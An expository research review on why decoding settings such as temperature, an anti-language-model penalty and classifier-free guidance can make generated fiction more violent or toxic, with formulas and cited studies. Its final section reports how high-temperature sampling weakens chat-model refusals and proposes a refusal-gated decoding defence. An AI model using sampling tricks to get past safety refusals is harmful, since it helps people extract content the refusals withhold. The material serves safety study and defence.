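A small increase in temperature therefore makes a token more likely only if its surprisal is above the entropy. In the earlier example of the stranger's coat, the entropy corresponds to a probability of about 39%, so a slightly higher temperature makes "letter", at 60%, less likely and "watch", "knife" and "grenade" more likely. By GPT-2's estimates, the average step in human text is about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens, which puts the threshold at about 8%. At such a step, a swear word with a 10% chance in an angry line of dialogue would become less likely if the temperature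 rose slightly.

This explanation predicts the reversal in the 2022 sweep, provided that a toxic opening raises enough toxic tokens above the cutoff. More recent models also follow the tone of their prompts closely. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven models toxic and non-toxic openings and estimated the highest toxicity score each would reach. The five base models scored 0.81 to 0.86 after toxic openings and 0.09 to 0.35 after non-toxic ones. The study didn't vary the decoding settings or measure the probability of individual tokens, so its results show how much the opening matters but not where the toxic words were in the probability distribution.

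The tail explanation is therefore most plausible for profanity in stories with tame premises, where a swear word is unexpected. It is much less plausible for violence in a story that begins like a horror film. In DeLucia and colleagues' example of the crying baby, the prompt may have already made blood fairly likely, in which case the rarity of blood in English as a whole would do little to explain why it appeared in the first sentence.

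## Second explanation: the setting favours wording tied to the prompt

The anti-language-model objective compares a word's probability with the prompt to its probability without it, and favours words that the prompt makes much more likely. "Blood", for example, is rare in English generally but common in murder stories, so the objective would tend to favour it after a prompt about a murder. After a violent prompt, many of the favoured words will be violent.

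One of the prompts DeLucia and colleagues used for their printed examples is about a large office where the staff fight to the death at noon every day and the survivors get a pay raise. Any decoding rule that ties a story more closely to that premise should make it more violent. If this explanation is right, the intense content came from the prompts, and the same setting would have kept a story about a picnic closer to its own prompt.

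### What the rule was meant to reward

Li and colleagues were trying to fix a repetitive chatbot. On film subtitles, four stock sentences, including "I don't know what you are talking about", made up 32% of its replies. They suspected that the cause was the usual decoding rule, which scores a reply on how well it follows from the question but not on how easily someone could guess the question from the reply. "I don't know" gives no clue to the question. With the penalty, the chatbot's reply to "How much time do you have here?" changed from "I don't know" to "Not long enough. Sorry, sir."

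Their measure of this two-way fit came from speech recognition. For a prompt S and a story T, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(S,T) = \log \frac{p(T|S)}{p(T)}$$

Swapping S and T gives the same value. PMI is positive if the prompt makes the story more likely, negative if the prompt makes it less likely, and zero if the prompt doesn't change its probability. If the prompt makes a story ten times as likely, the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

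At λ = 1, the anti-language-model score is simply the PMI. DeLucia and colleagues never went above 0.5, so their score was a mixture. Adding and subtracting λ log p(T|S) separates the two ingredients:

$$\log p(T|S) - \lambda \log p(T) = (1-\lambda)\log p(T|S) + \lambda\,\mathrm{PMI}(S,T)$$

Li and colleagues derived an equivalent version that uses log p(S|T) in place of the PMI. The two terms differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the substitution doesn't change which story is chosen.

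The PMI term increases the importance of the prompt, as DeLucia and colleagues said. But the other term gives ordinary likelihood a weight of 1 − λ instead of 1, which has an effect even if the prompt is irrelevant.

### The temperature inside the formula

In the 2020 experiment the model drew one token at a time. Write p(v|S) for the probability of token v given the prompt and the story so far, and p(v) for its probability given only the story so far. Before any truncation, the penalty makes the chance of drawing v proportional to

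$$\frac{p(v|S)}{p(v)^{\lambda}} = p(v|S)^{\,1-\lambda}\left(\frac{p(v|S)}{p(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If the prompt doesn't change the candidates' probabilities, the ratio in brackets is 1 for all of them, which leaves p(v|S) raised to the power 1 − λ. The temperature formula raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so the penalty then has the same effect as a temperature of 1/(1 − λ). This temperature is 1.11 at λ = 0.1, 1.25 at 0.2, 1.54 at 0.35 and 2 at 0.5.

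Even with an irrelevant prompt, the penalty promotes unlikely words, just as a higher temperature would, so its formula already produces the effect that the tail explanation describes. The two explanations make different predictions only where the prompt changes the candidates' relative odds.

This probably happens most at the start of a story. Once the text has mentioned a killer, the model can predict a knife without the prompt, so p(v) moves closer to p(v|S). Li and colleagues argued that the input's influence fades as a reply gets longer. As it fades, the penalty comes to have the same effect as a high temperature, which may be one reason the ungrammatical passages in their output tended to come late.

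### An example with two words

Suppose a tame word has a probability of 0.20 both with and without the prompt, while an intense word has a probability of 0.05 with the prompt and 0.02 without it. With no penalty, the tame word is four times as likely as the intense one. That ratio falls to about 1.8 at λ = 0.35 and about 1.3 at λ = 0.5. A temperature of 1.54, the equivalent of λ = 0.35, would lower it only to about 2.5. The rest of the fall occurs because the prompt makes the intense word two and a half times as likely as it is without the prompt.

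Other numbers give quite different results. The table shows how often the model would choose the intense word if these two words were the only options. The first row is the example above.

| Situation | Intense word: with / without prompt | Tame word: with / without prompt | No penalty | T = 1.54 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt makes a rare intense word likelier | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 20% | 29% | 36% |
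| The prompt makes the intense word the favourite | 0.30 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 75% | 67% | 87% |
| The prompt makes a rare intense word rarer | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 5% | 12% | 10% |
| The intense word is the generic one | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 80% | 71% | 64% |

Compared with no penalty, the rule favours the word that is less likely without the prompt, but compared with the equivalent temperature, it favours the word that gets the bigger boost from the prompt.

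The second row best distinguishes the explanations. If a horror premise has already made "blood" the most likely word, a higher temperature makes it less common, but the penalty makes it even more common. In the 2022 toxicity sweep, more diverse settings reduced toxicity after toxic openings. The anti-language-model objective could well increase it.

In the third row, a harmless prompt makes the intense word less likely than usual. The penalty still doubles the word's share because the flattening outweighs the effect of the prompt, so a story with a gentle premise may not be gentle.

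In the last row, the intense word is the cliché, so the penalty suppresses it. This could happen with a model trained on fiction in which characters swear constantly. If the prompt calls for something more specific, such as a remark about bread, the penalty would make swearing less likely.

### Did the stories follow their prompts more closely?

DeLucia and colleagues found that the stories' average relevance rating rose only slightly up to λ = 0.2 and then fell. If the penalty worked mainly by tying stories to their prompts, the rating should have kept rising with λ, because the raters were asked to judge relevance by theme, vocabulary and plot events, which is fairly close to what PMI measures.

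Their automatic measures don't support this explanation either. As λ increased, each story used a wider range of words, but the stories became more similar to each other in meaning, as measured by a sentence-comparison model. Raising top-p had the same two effects. If the stories had followed their 100 different prompts more closely, they should have become less similar. This evidence is weak because the similarity measure didn't correlate well with any of the human ratings, but it suggests that the penalty's effect is more like added randomness than closer adherence to the prompt.

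The flattening may have hidden a real increase in relevance. At λ = 0.5 the first 20 tokens had the equivalent of a temperature of 2 built in, and a garbled opening can make any story seem irrelevant. One way to check is to look at a method that boosts the prompt without flattening anything. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted such a method from image generation. It makes the probability of a token proportional to

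$$\frac{p(v|S)^{\gamma}}{p(v)^{\gamma-1}}$$

where γ is the strength and γ = 1 means no guidance. The exponents γ and −(γ − 1) add up to 1, so if the prompt makes no difference, the distribution stays exactly as it was. The 2020 rule is the same as this guidance at γ = 1/(1 − λ), followed by a temperature of 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, both numbers are 2.

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on the chatbot GPT4All with instructions such as writing a sad response. They subtracted the model's predictions under its default instruction instead of under no prompt. At γ = 3, people judged the guided reply better at following the instruction 75% of the time, and its relevance to the user's question fell only once γ reached 4. The prompt boost at λ = 0.5 is much weaker than guidance at γ = 4, so the flattening is the likelier cause of the drop in relevance. However, a chatbot answering questions differs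 greatly from GPT-2 writing fiction. Guidance also worsened results at lower strengths in some tasks. One code-writing model solved 19.5% of problems on its first attempt without guidance, 20.9% at γ = 1.5 and 16.5% at γ = 2.

The printed stories about the crying baby show two ways of following a prompt. The bloodied child at λ = 0.2 is a natural development of a sinister premise, while the story at λ = 0.5 opens with words copied from the prompt, "pick up your child and leave the room". Copied phrases have a very high PMI because they are far more likely with the prompt than without it. But these words are harmless, so the story is tied to its prompt without being violent. This might partly explain why the intense content seemed to peak below the highest setting.

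Sanchez and colleagues also give an example of guidance making some intense words more likely and others less likely. They gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and ranked possible next words by how much the prompt raised or lowered their probability. "Destroying" and "crashing" were near the top at different points in the text, while "hostages" and "bombed" were near the bottom. Stories about dragons involve destruction more often than hostage-taking. The rankings come from a single prompt, and a word near the top may still be too improbable to appear, but they fit the idea that the prompt determines which intense words become more likely.

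Swearing and sexual jokes are harder to explain this way, unless the premise calls for them. A prompt may also set the genre. In the 2020 training data, a marker separated each premise from its story. If the model made its unprompted predictions without that marker, the penalty would have favoured anything typical of Reddit fiction, perhaps including profanity. Making those predictions with the marker but without the premise would test this.

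### Truncation before or after the penalty

DeLucia and colleagues combined the penalty with top-p sampling (p = 0.7), and the order in which the two are applied could matter more than the value of λ.

The order of truncation and the penalty can determine whether a violent word can be chosen. In the example of the stranger reaching into his coat, suppose the prompt says that he is an assassin, and the model's probabilities are 0.60 for "letter", 0.30 for "watch", 0.08 for "knife" and 0.02 for "grenade". Without the prompt, they would be 0.67, 0.32, 0.005 and 0.005. If truncation comes first, top-p at 0.7 keeps only "letter" and "watch", and no value of λ can restore "knife". If the penalty comes first, λ = 0.35 raises "knife" to 0.29, ahead of "watch". Top-p then keeps "knife", and rescaling brings its probability to 0.31.

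The paper doesn't specify whether the penalty was applied before or after top-p. DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues explain in their code repository, *gpt2-narrative-decoding*, that the penalty ran on a modified version of a text-generation library from the company Hugging Face. The unmodified code, in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.generation_utils*, first adjusts the scores, for example to discourage repetition, then applies temperature and top-p, and then draws a token. A penalty would naturally go with the other score adjustments, so it seems more likely that it came before top-p, although the modified code could have done something else.

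The results also suggest that the penalty was applied before truncation. DeLucia and colleagues counted the tokens that top-p left available and found that it often left just one, even at settings of 0.7 and above. If truncation had come first, the penalty could not have changed which token was chosen at those steps, and it would be surprising for 20 tokens of penalty to lower all four ratings significantly at λ = 0.5. The story at 0.35 begins "Sitting next to her bed hung cardboard boxes", which also reads as if the penalty had let in some unlikely words.

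*Contrastive Decoding* shows why the order matters. The method subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's at full strength. In one case, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, so it scored higher than sensible continuations. The researchers therefore discard any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability before they subtract.

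A partial penalty is less dangerous, but it can still make absurd tokens much more likely. With no penalty, a sensible word with a probability of 10% under both models is about 33 million times as likely as "NetMessage". At λ = 0.5, it is only about 30 times as likely.

### Current methods that subtract one distribution from another

*Contrastive Decoding* and classifier-free guidance are closely related to the 2020 rule. Replacing the small model in contrastive decoding with the large model, given a restricted view of the prompt, produces Li and colleagues' objective at full strength. The objective is also still in use. *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation* (Sia, DeLucia and Duh, 2023) applied a version with a decaying penalty to translation. In some settings, it gained up to 20 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations.

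These projects measured outcomes such as accuracy, coherence and translation quality, which provide little evidence about violent, sexual or profane content. Sanchez and colleagues wrote that following a prompt more closely might have unforeseen effects and that they could not conclude the method was risk-free.

Other researchers have used subtraction to reduce toxicity. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (2024) trains a second model to write toxic text, then steers the main model away from the second model's predictions after removing implausible tokens. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) needs only one model, which it runs three times for each token, once normally, once with an added example of the desired quality and once with an example of the opposite. This reduced toxicity, especially in smaller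 models, and the same method can also encourage a property.

The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the method subtracts. Subtracting toxic predictions makes text less toxic, so subtracting tame ones should make it more toxic. The 2020 penalty should increase violence most when the prompt makes the model more violent than it would be without one, as a horror premise often does.

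## Third explanation: training text and opening words set the tone

Decoding settings can only select from continuations that a model has learned to produce, and under the third explanation, training text determines what the unlikely ones contain. After "The stranger reached into his coat and took out a", they might include a dormouse if the model was trained on children's books, and a severed finger if it was trained on crime fiction. The same setting could therefore make one model more violent and another only odder. Under the same explanation, an unusual word early in a story changes the probabilities of every later word, so once intense content begins, more of it becomes probable.

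### What the training text contains

GPT-2 was trained first on WebText and then, in the 2020 experiment, on WritingPrompts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran Perspective API on WebText in *RealToxicityPrompts* and found that 4.3% of its documents had a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Similar shares scored at least 0.5 for sexual content (4.4%), threats (4.2%) and profanity (4.1%). OpenAI had excluded pages linked from certain sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums, but links to at least 63,000 of the documents had appeared on forums that Reddit has banned or restricted.

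Fiction may contain more toxic language. In a sample of 100,000 sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 books, 9.1% scored at least 0.5 for toxicity. One flagged passage is just a character shouting insults at another. Shares of sentences and documents aren't directly comparable, but GPT-1, an older OpenAI model trained on those books, needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce toxic text.

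There seems to be no published count of violent or profane stories in WritingPrompts itself. The closest evidence is in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024), which compares 272,600 of its stories with stories that GPT-3.5, a chat model, wrote for the same prompts. Based on the words describing them, the main characters in the human-written stories scored as less positive, less in control and more "aroused", meaning active or agitated. That fits a collection with plenty of danger in it, but GPT-3.5 writes unusually politely, which could make any human author's stories seem darker by comparison. As a rough guide to amateur fiction online, *Trigger Warnings* (2022) reports that 571,525 of 7,866,512 works on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, or about 7%, had a label for graphic violence.

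Newer models learn from much larger web collections. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, and C4 and FineWeb, which are filtered. They separated harmful pages from neutral ones on the same subject, such as news reports of a riot.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
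| Harmful, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Harmful sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Promoting hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Neutral pages about hate or violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The figures for violence are rough because GPT-4o caught only 61% of the harmful violent pages in an expert-labelled test set, compared with 87% of the harmful sexual ones. Still, the filtered collections have much less harmful sexual content than Common Crawl and no less violence. The filtering method may be part of the reason. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes two common methods, which are removing text that contains a word from a list of bad words and removing text that a toxicity classifier flags. C4 and FineWeb used lists of hateful and sexual keywords, which can easily miss a murder described in ordinary words. A model trained on these collections might therefore have fewer pornographic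 continuations in its tail than one trained on raw web text, but just as many violent ones.

### Same decoding, different training text

The best evidence that training text matters comes from Gehman and colleagues, who changed the training and kept the decoding fixed. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, using the least toxic 2% of a large collection for one version and the most toxic 2% for another. They sampled passages of up to 20 tokens from each version at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. The table shows how often at least one of 25 passages scored 0.5 or more for toxicity.

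| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained further on the least toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on the most toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Without a prompt, every passage is an independent draw from the same distribution, so we can work back to the rate for a single passage. That rate is about 1.6% for ordinary GPT-2, 0.4% after further training on the mild text and 10% after further training on the toxic text, a roughly 25-fold difference between the two retrained versions. WritingPrompts has about twice as many stories as these sets had documents, so training on it could plausibly have changed GPT-2's tone a lot too.

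A chat model trained partly on toxic text can end up less toxic than one trained without it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, adding between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Adding 10% raised toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts from 31 to 46 on a 100-point scale. But after a round of training on an AI model's preferences between answers, the model with 4chan text in its training data scored 13, compared with 30 for the model trained only on C4.

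Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a model needs examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things, and that later training can then suppress it more precisely. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan text. The models were very small, and the researchers say the best proportion of toxic text for other models would have to be found by experiment. But the result means that filtering the training text doesn't guarantee a less toxic chat model.

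Neither experiment compared decoding settings. They show that training text changes how much toxic text a model writes, but not whether the toxic words are in the tail, where a higher temperature would make them more likely. A direct test would train one copy of GPT-2 on children's stories and another on horror, then raise λ or the temperature by the same amount in both. If this explanation is right, the horror model should become more violent, while the children's story model should mostly become stranger.

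### How opening words steer the rest

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing a single token with another probable one can sometimes redirect the rest of the text. If a story's first sentence mentions a "spaceship" instead of a "hotel", the model will predict a different sort of second sentence. Most tokens shouldn't matter this much, since swapping one adjective for another usually changes only the wording, but a few determine what the text is about.

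Each document used to train CTRL, a 2019 model, began with a label indicating its source. Gehman and colleagues prompted the model with only a label and found that, with the same decoding settings, its output was markedly less toxic after the label for Wikipedia than after the label for web links. When they added half a sentence from the web after the label, most of the difference disappeared, presumably because those words were a stronger clue to what should follow.

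Models can also produce toxic text without a toxic opening. With no prompt, the highest toxicity score among 100 passages averaged more than 0.5 for each of the five models tested, including GPT-3. For most of the models, that average passed 0.9 within 1,000 passages. Even if the decoding settings never change, GPT-2's rate of 1.6% toxic passages means a 33% chance of at least one in 25 passages and an 80% chance in 100.

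The table's 48% figure for non-toxic prompts comes from openings that are more likely to lead to toxic text than typical harmless ones. Gehman and colleagues chose 100,000 web sentences so that half were toxic, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Only about 22,000 of these prompts were toxic by themselves, so over a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the beginnings of toxic sentences. Some stop just after an opening quotation mark or the words "full of".

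Du, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *GLaM*, tested a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 10,000 of the same prompts. They sampled 25 continuations of each, up to 100 tokens long, with top-k at 40. The toxicity of the model's continuations rose with that of the prompts and stayed close to it across the whole range. The original human continuations became slightly *less* toxic as the prompts became more so. Du and colleagues suggest that models follow their prompts too closely, for example by repeating phrases. But the human comparison is misleading, as they partly acknowledge. The way the sentences were chosen contributes to the downward trend in the human continuations, because a toxic sentence with a mild first half must contain its toxicity in the second half.

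Later base models behave similarly to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GLaM. In a 2026 comparison, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu found a wide gap between toxic and non-toxic openings in all five base models tested. Mendu and colleagues tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families on 10,376 openings from web pages. They labelled 76% of the results harmful when the opening was harmful, and 12% when it was not. The 76% figure is inflated because the label covered the opening and the completion together.

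The second number is more interesting because these models used greedy decoding, which always picks the token the model rates most likely. Even so, about one in eight of the openings that weren't harmful led to harmful text. The researchers used atypical openings, cutting each passage where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and they counted misinformation as harm. But the result shows that an opening can be enough to lead a model to harmful text, even without a diverse decoding setting.

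### Why 20 tokens could darken a whole story

The 2020 penalty acted on only the first 20 tokens of each story, yet DeLucia and colleagues had the impression that the subject matter became more intense overall. The rarity of violent words, or their connection to the prompt, can explain why the penalty would favour them while it was active, but not why the other nine-tenths of the story would be more intense, since decoding was back to normal by then. If openings set the tone, the penalty could have affected the whole story by changing only the first sentence.

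A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each sentence of a story is either tame or intense. After a tame sentence, the next one is intense with probability a = 2%. After an intense sentence, the next one is tame with probability b = 20%. These numbers are invented, but they capture the idea that intensity is rare and tends to persist. The difference that an intense first sentence makes to the chance of intensity k sentences later is

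$$(1 - a - b)^k = 0.78^k$$

That is 78% for the second sentence, 37% for the fifth and 7% for the twelfth. Summed over a 12-sentence story, about the length of those in the 2020 experiment, the average is 5.0 intense sentences after an intense opening and 0.7 after a tame one.

Suppose the penalty raises the share of intense openings from 5% to 15% and changes nothing else. The average number of intense sentences per story then rises by 47%, from 0.91 to 1.35. About three-quarters of that increase comes after the first sentence, when the penalty is no longer active.

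The model does not explain why intense openings become more common. Intense wording might be less probable than tame wording, or the prompt might favour it. The opening would then amplify an effect that had another cause. The model also implies that the effect should fade as a story goes on, because stories return to their usual mixture of sentences. A 12-sentence story is too short for them to return fully, but a 100-sentence story would end much the same way whatever its opening. Researchers could test this explanation by labelling only the text after token 20 and checking whether the extra intensity is limited to stories with an intense opening.

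Yang and colleagues found that chat models have very few plausible words to choose from at the start of a reply, so a more random setting may be less likely to make a story open violently in these models than in other models.

### Shouldn't stories drift toward tame subjects too?

If one odd word can turn a story about a picnic into one about a murder, another should be able to do the reverse. A more random setting should then produce both kinds of change, so it isn't obvious why it would increase the total amount of intense content.

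There is some evidence that models drift mostly toward tame text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 50 times. They used six chat models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it). Toxicity fell very quickly to nearly zero. Across all the qualities they measured, the pull toward a fixed level was strongest when the model was told to continue the text. In a smaller comparison, two base models ended up at about the same low toxicity as their chat versions, although the pull was weaker.

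Each copy of the model saw only the previous copy's output, so an insult disappeared for good as soon as one copy left it out. When a model writes a single story, the insult stays in the text and continues to influence what follows. The classifier measured rude and disrespectful language, so a murder described in polite language could have gone undetected through all 50 rounds. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that dark content will take over once it appears.

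The usual reply to the objection is that most stories start out tame and can't become much tamer, so any change of subject that affects their intensity has to increase it. Suppose a more random setting doubles both probabilities in the model above, to a = 4% and b = 40%. In a very long story, the share of intense sentences would be 9% under either setting. But among 12-sentence stories with a tame opening, the proportion with at least one intense sentence rises from 20% to 36%. A reader comparing the two sets would conclude that the new setting had made the stories darker.

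The same change has the opposite effect on stories with an intense opening, where the average number of intense sentences falls from 5.0 to 3.2. This matches the reversal Xu and colleagues found with toxic prompts. The last row of the table from Gehman and colleagues shows a similar pattern. The model trained on the most toxic text produced toxic passages less often after a non-toxic prompt than with no prompt, because a harmless opening moved it away from its normal tone.

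The reply therefore depends on its assumption about the starting point, which is doubtful for WritingPrompts. With premises like the crying baby or the office fights to the death, more randomness could just as easily lead a story away from violence. Sorting the 2020 prompts into dark and harmless ones and counting the intense stories in each group would show whether the increase came mainly from the harmless prompts.

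## Fourth explanation: in chat models, random sampling weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. When somebody asks for something violent or abusive, the content of the response depends mostly on whether the model refuses or answers, and the first few words may settle that. Under the fourth explanation, a refusal is the most probable opening, but random sampling sometimes picks a different one. This could make violent or abusive responses more common even if the wording within answers gets no darker.

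If this explanation is right, random sampling should increase violent, sexual or profane content mainly on requests that the model would usually refuse, and much less on requests that it already answers harmlessly.

### Why the first few words matter

Refusals tend to start with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares chat models from the Llama and Gemma families with their base versions and finds that the next-token distributions differ much more over the first few tokens of a reply than later on. Models without safety training also produced fewer harmful replies when the researchers put a refusal phrase at the start. Much of a chat model's apparent caution may therefore depend on how its reply begins.

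*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons for this. People usually refuse at the start of a reply, so the example answers in the training data do too. Training also penalises a model for moving far from its original probabilities, which favours changing only a few tokens. Finally, early tokens strongly influence later ones, so changing the start is enough.

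Suppose a chat model has a 97% chance of opening its reply with a refusal and a 3% chance of opening with an answer. With greedy decoding, it always refuses. With sampling at T = 1, it answers 3% of the time, and the temperature formula raises this to 9% at T = 1.5 and 15% at T = 2.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a different design, in which the model writes an assessment of the request and an explicit decision before replying. The effect of its safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. An odd first word in the reply should therefore matter less, although random sampling could still disturb the assessment.

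### What happens to refusals at high temperature

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They tested seven openly available chat models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts from three safety tests. Of the prompts, 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. For each prompt, they recorded the greedy reply and sampled ten replies at each of three temperatures (1.0, 1.5 and 2.0). Replies could be up to 128 tokens long.

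Each reply was classed as a refusal or not, and as harmful or not, by a vote of three classifier models, and a separate filter caught garbled text. Three of the researchers also labelled 50 replies, and their majority label matched the classifiers' vote on 45. In the other five, the classifiers had counted an answer as a refusal.

At temperature 2.0, sampling kept 91.9% of the greedy refusals on average, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across the models and three tests. Repeated sampling makes it more likely that a refusal will be lost at least once. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

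The table gives these results by model, along with two other measures. The columns on harmful prompts combine the three tests and include prompts that the model did not refuse under greedy decoding. The last column gives the share of samples that were harmful for prompts whose greedy answer was harmless.

| Model | At least one non-refusal in ten, T = 1.0 | At least one non-refusal in ten, T = 2.0 | Harmful prompts refused, greedy | Harmful prompts refused, T = 2.0 | Harmless answer turned harmful, T = 2.0 |
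|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 1.15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 87.3% | 85.0% | 0.72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 88.6% | 80.0% | 0.74% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 1.03% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 1.13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 79.2% | 78.3% | 0.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 1.40% |

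The 91.9% figure makes the effect look larger than it is. It covers only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it starts at 100% and can only fall. Over all the harmful prompts, the average refusal rate fell less, from 83.2% to 79.7%, because sampling also produced some refusals where greedy decoding had not. Part of the fall comes from garbled text, which doesn't count as a refusal. Garbled text was most common in Qwen3.8-27B, where it made up as much as 7.2% of the samples on one test.

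Random sampling overturns some refusals much more often than others. When Qwen2.5-7B had refused a harmful prompt under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its samples at T = 2.0 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 47% of them would have produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The actual figure was 25.1%, because the non-refusals were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

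Losing a refusal isn't always harmful. About 11% of the greedy refusals were replies to prompts that the tests label harmless, so losing one of those may be an improvement. Even when the request is harmful, the model can give a safe reply without refusing. Howard and colleagues examined 31 prompts where the greedy reply began as if to help and then declined. In 310 samples at T = 2.0, they found 104 coherent non-refusals but only 31 harmful replies.

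### Refusing in other words

When sampling missed the standard refusal opening, Qwen2.5-7B usually still refused in another way, for example by advising against the request or pointing out that it was illegal. For harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T = 1.0 to 47.3% at T = 2.0, but the share with any kind of refusal fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%.

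One reason may be that a model's tendency to refuse is already present before it writes the first word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model later refused and one that it didn't, the classifier scored the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Sampling a different first word doesn't erase that internal state, which can still lead the model to refuse later in the reply.

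Random sampling seems to weaken refusals a little. The researchers tracked internal features of Qwen2.5-7B that tend to be active during refusals. One was active at 48.7% of the first four token positions at a temperature of 1, but at only 41.4% at a temperature of 2. Comparable features unrelated to refusal hardly changed. The refusal feature was still active at least once in about 79% of replies at either temperature, so it was active for less of the opening but seldom disappeared.

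### Does everything else get darker too?

When the greedy answer was harmless, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples at T = 2.0 were harmful. This is evidence against the idea that a high temperature makes a chat model's writing more harmful in general. If it did, harmless answers should also have turned harmful fairly often, since there was no refusal to prevent it. The true effect may be even smaller, because Howard and colleagues give no matching figure for T = 1.0 and the classifiers may have wrongly labeled some samples as harmful.

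However, the result doesn't show what would happen in fiction. The classifiers detected harmful replies, not violence or swearing, so a murder in a detective story could count as harmless at every temperature, even if the description became bloodier. The prompts also came from safety tests rather than story premises, and the replies stopped at 128 tokens, too short for most stories.

Truncation also limits what the result shows, because six of the seven models could choose only from their 20 or 64 most probable tokens. The test therefore provides little evidence about less probable tokens. Without such a limit, temperatures this high may be unusable. When the researchers tried Llama-3.1-8B with top-p at 0.9 and no top-k limit, their filter flagged 70.5% of its replies as garbled at T = 1.5 and nearly all of them at T = 2.0. They switched that model to a stricter truncation rule for the main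 experiment.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) suggests that fiction should be tested separately. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used Perspective API to score ChatGPT's replies to 52,002 ordinary instructions. Creative writing had the highest average toxicity of seven kinds of task, at 0.036, compared with 0.023 for requests for information and 0.018 for coding. All of these averages are very low, but one creative reply reached 0.762. The same instructions would be a poor test of refusals, because so few of them call for one.

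To test whether chat models write darker fiction at high temperatures, researchers could give them harmless and sinister story premises, exclude refusals, and have readers grade the violence and swearing at each temperature. This would separate changes in what the model refuses to write from changes in how it writes. Researchers would also need to record stories that tone down a dark premise, since a count of refusals would miss them.

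### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy. Before sampling a reply, their method, refusal-gated decoding, uses greedy decoding to check whether the model would refuse:

1. The model starts a greedy reply, and after each token the method compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the text no longer fits any of them, the method discards it and samples a reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
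3. If the text still fits after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. A reply that still fits when it is complete goes to the user as the refusal.

Most checks on ordinary requests end within a few tokens. The method throws those tokens away, so the sampled reply comes from the same distribution as it would without the check. A writer who wants varied stories loses no variety, provided the model would have agreed to the request.

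At T = 2.0, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that were kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. For requests that the model didn't refuse, the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time, while generating a full greedy reply first would have nearly doubled that time. A variant that uses the model's internal activity can often skip the check, which cuts the delay to 0.5% or less.

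The researchers compared refusal-gated decoding with using a separate classifier to send risky-looking prompts to greedy decoding. Two such classifiers protected about as many refusals, but they also diverted many requests that the model would have answered. On one of the three tests, a classifier diverted as many as 77% of those requests, compared with under 2% for refusal-gated decoding in every test.

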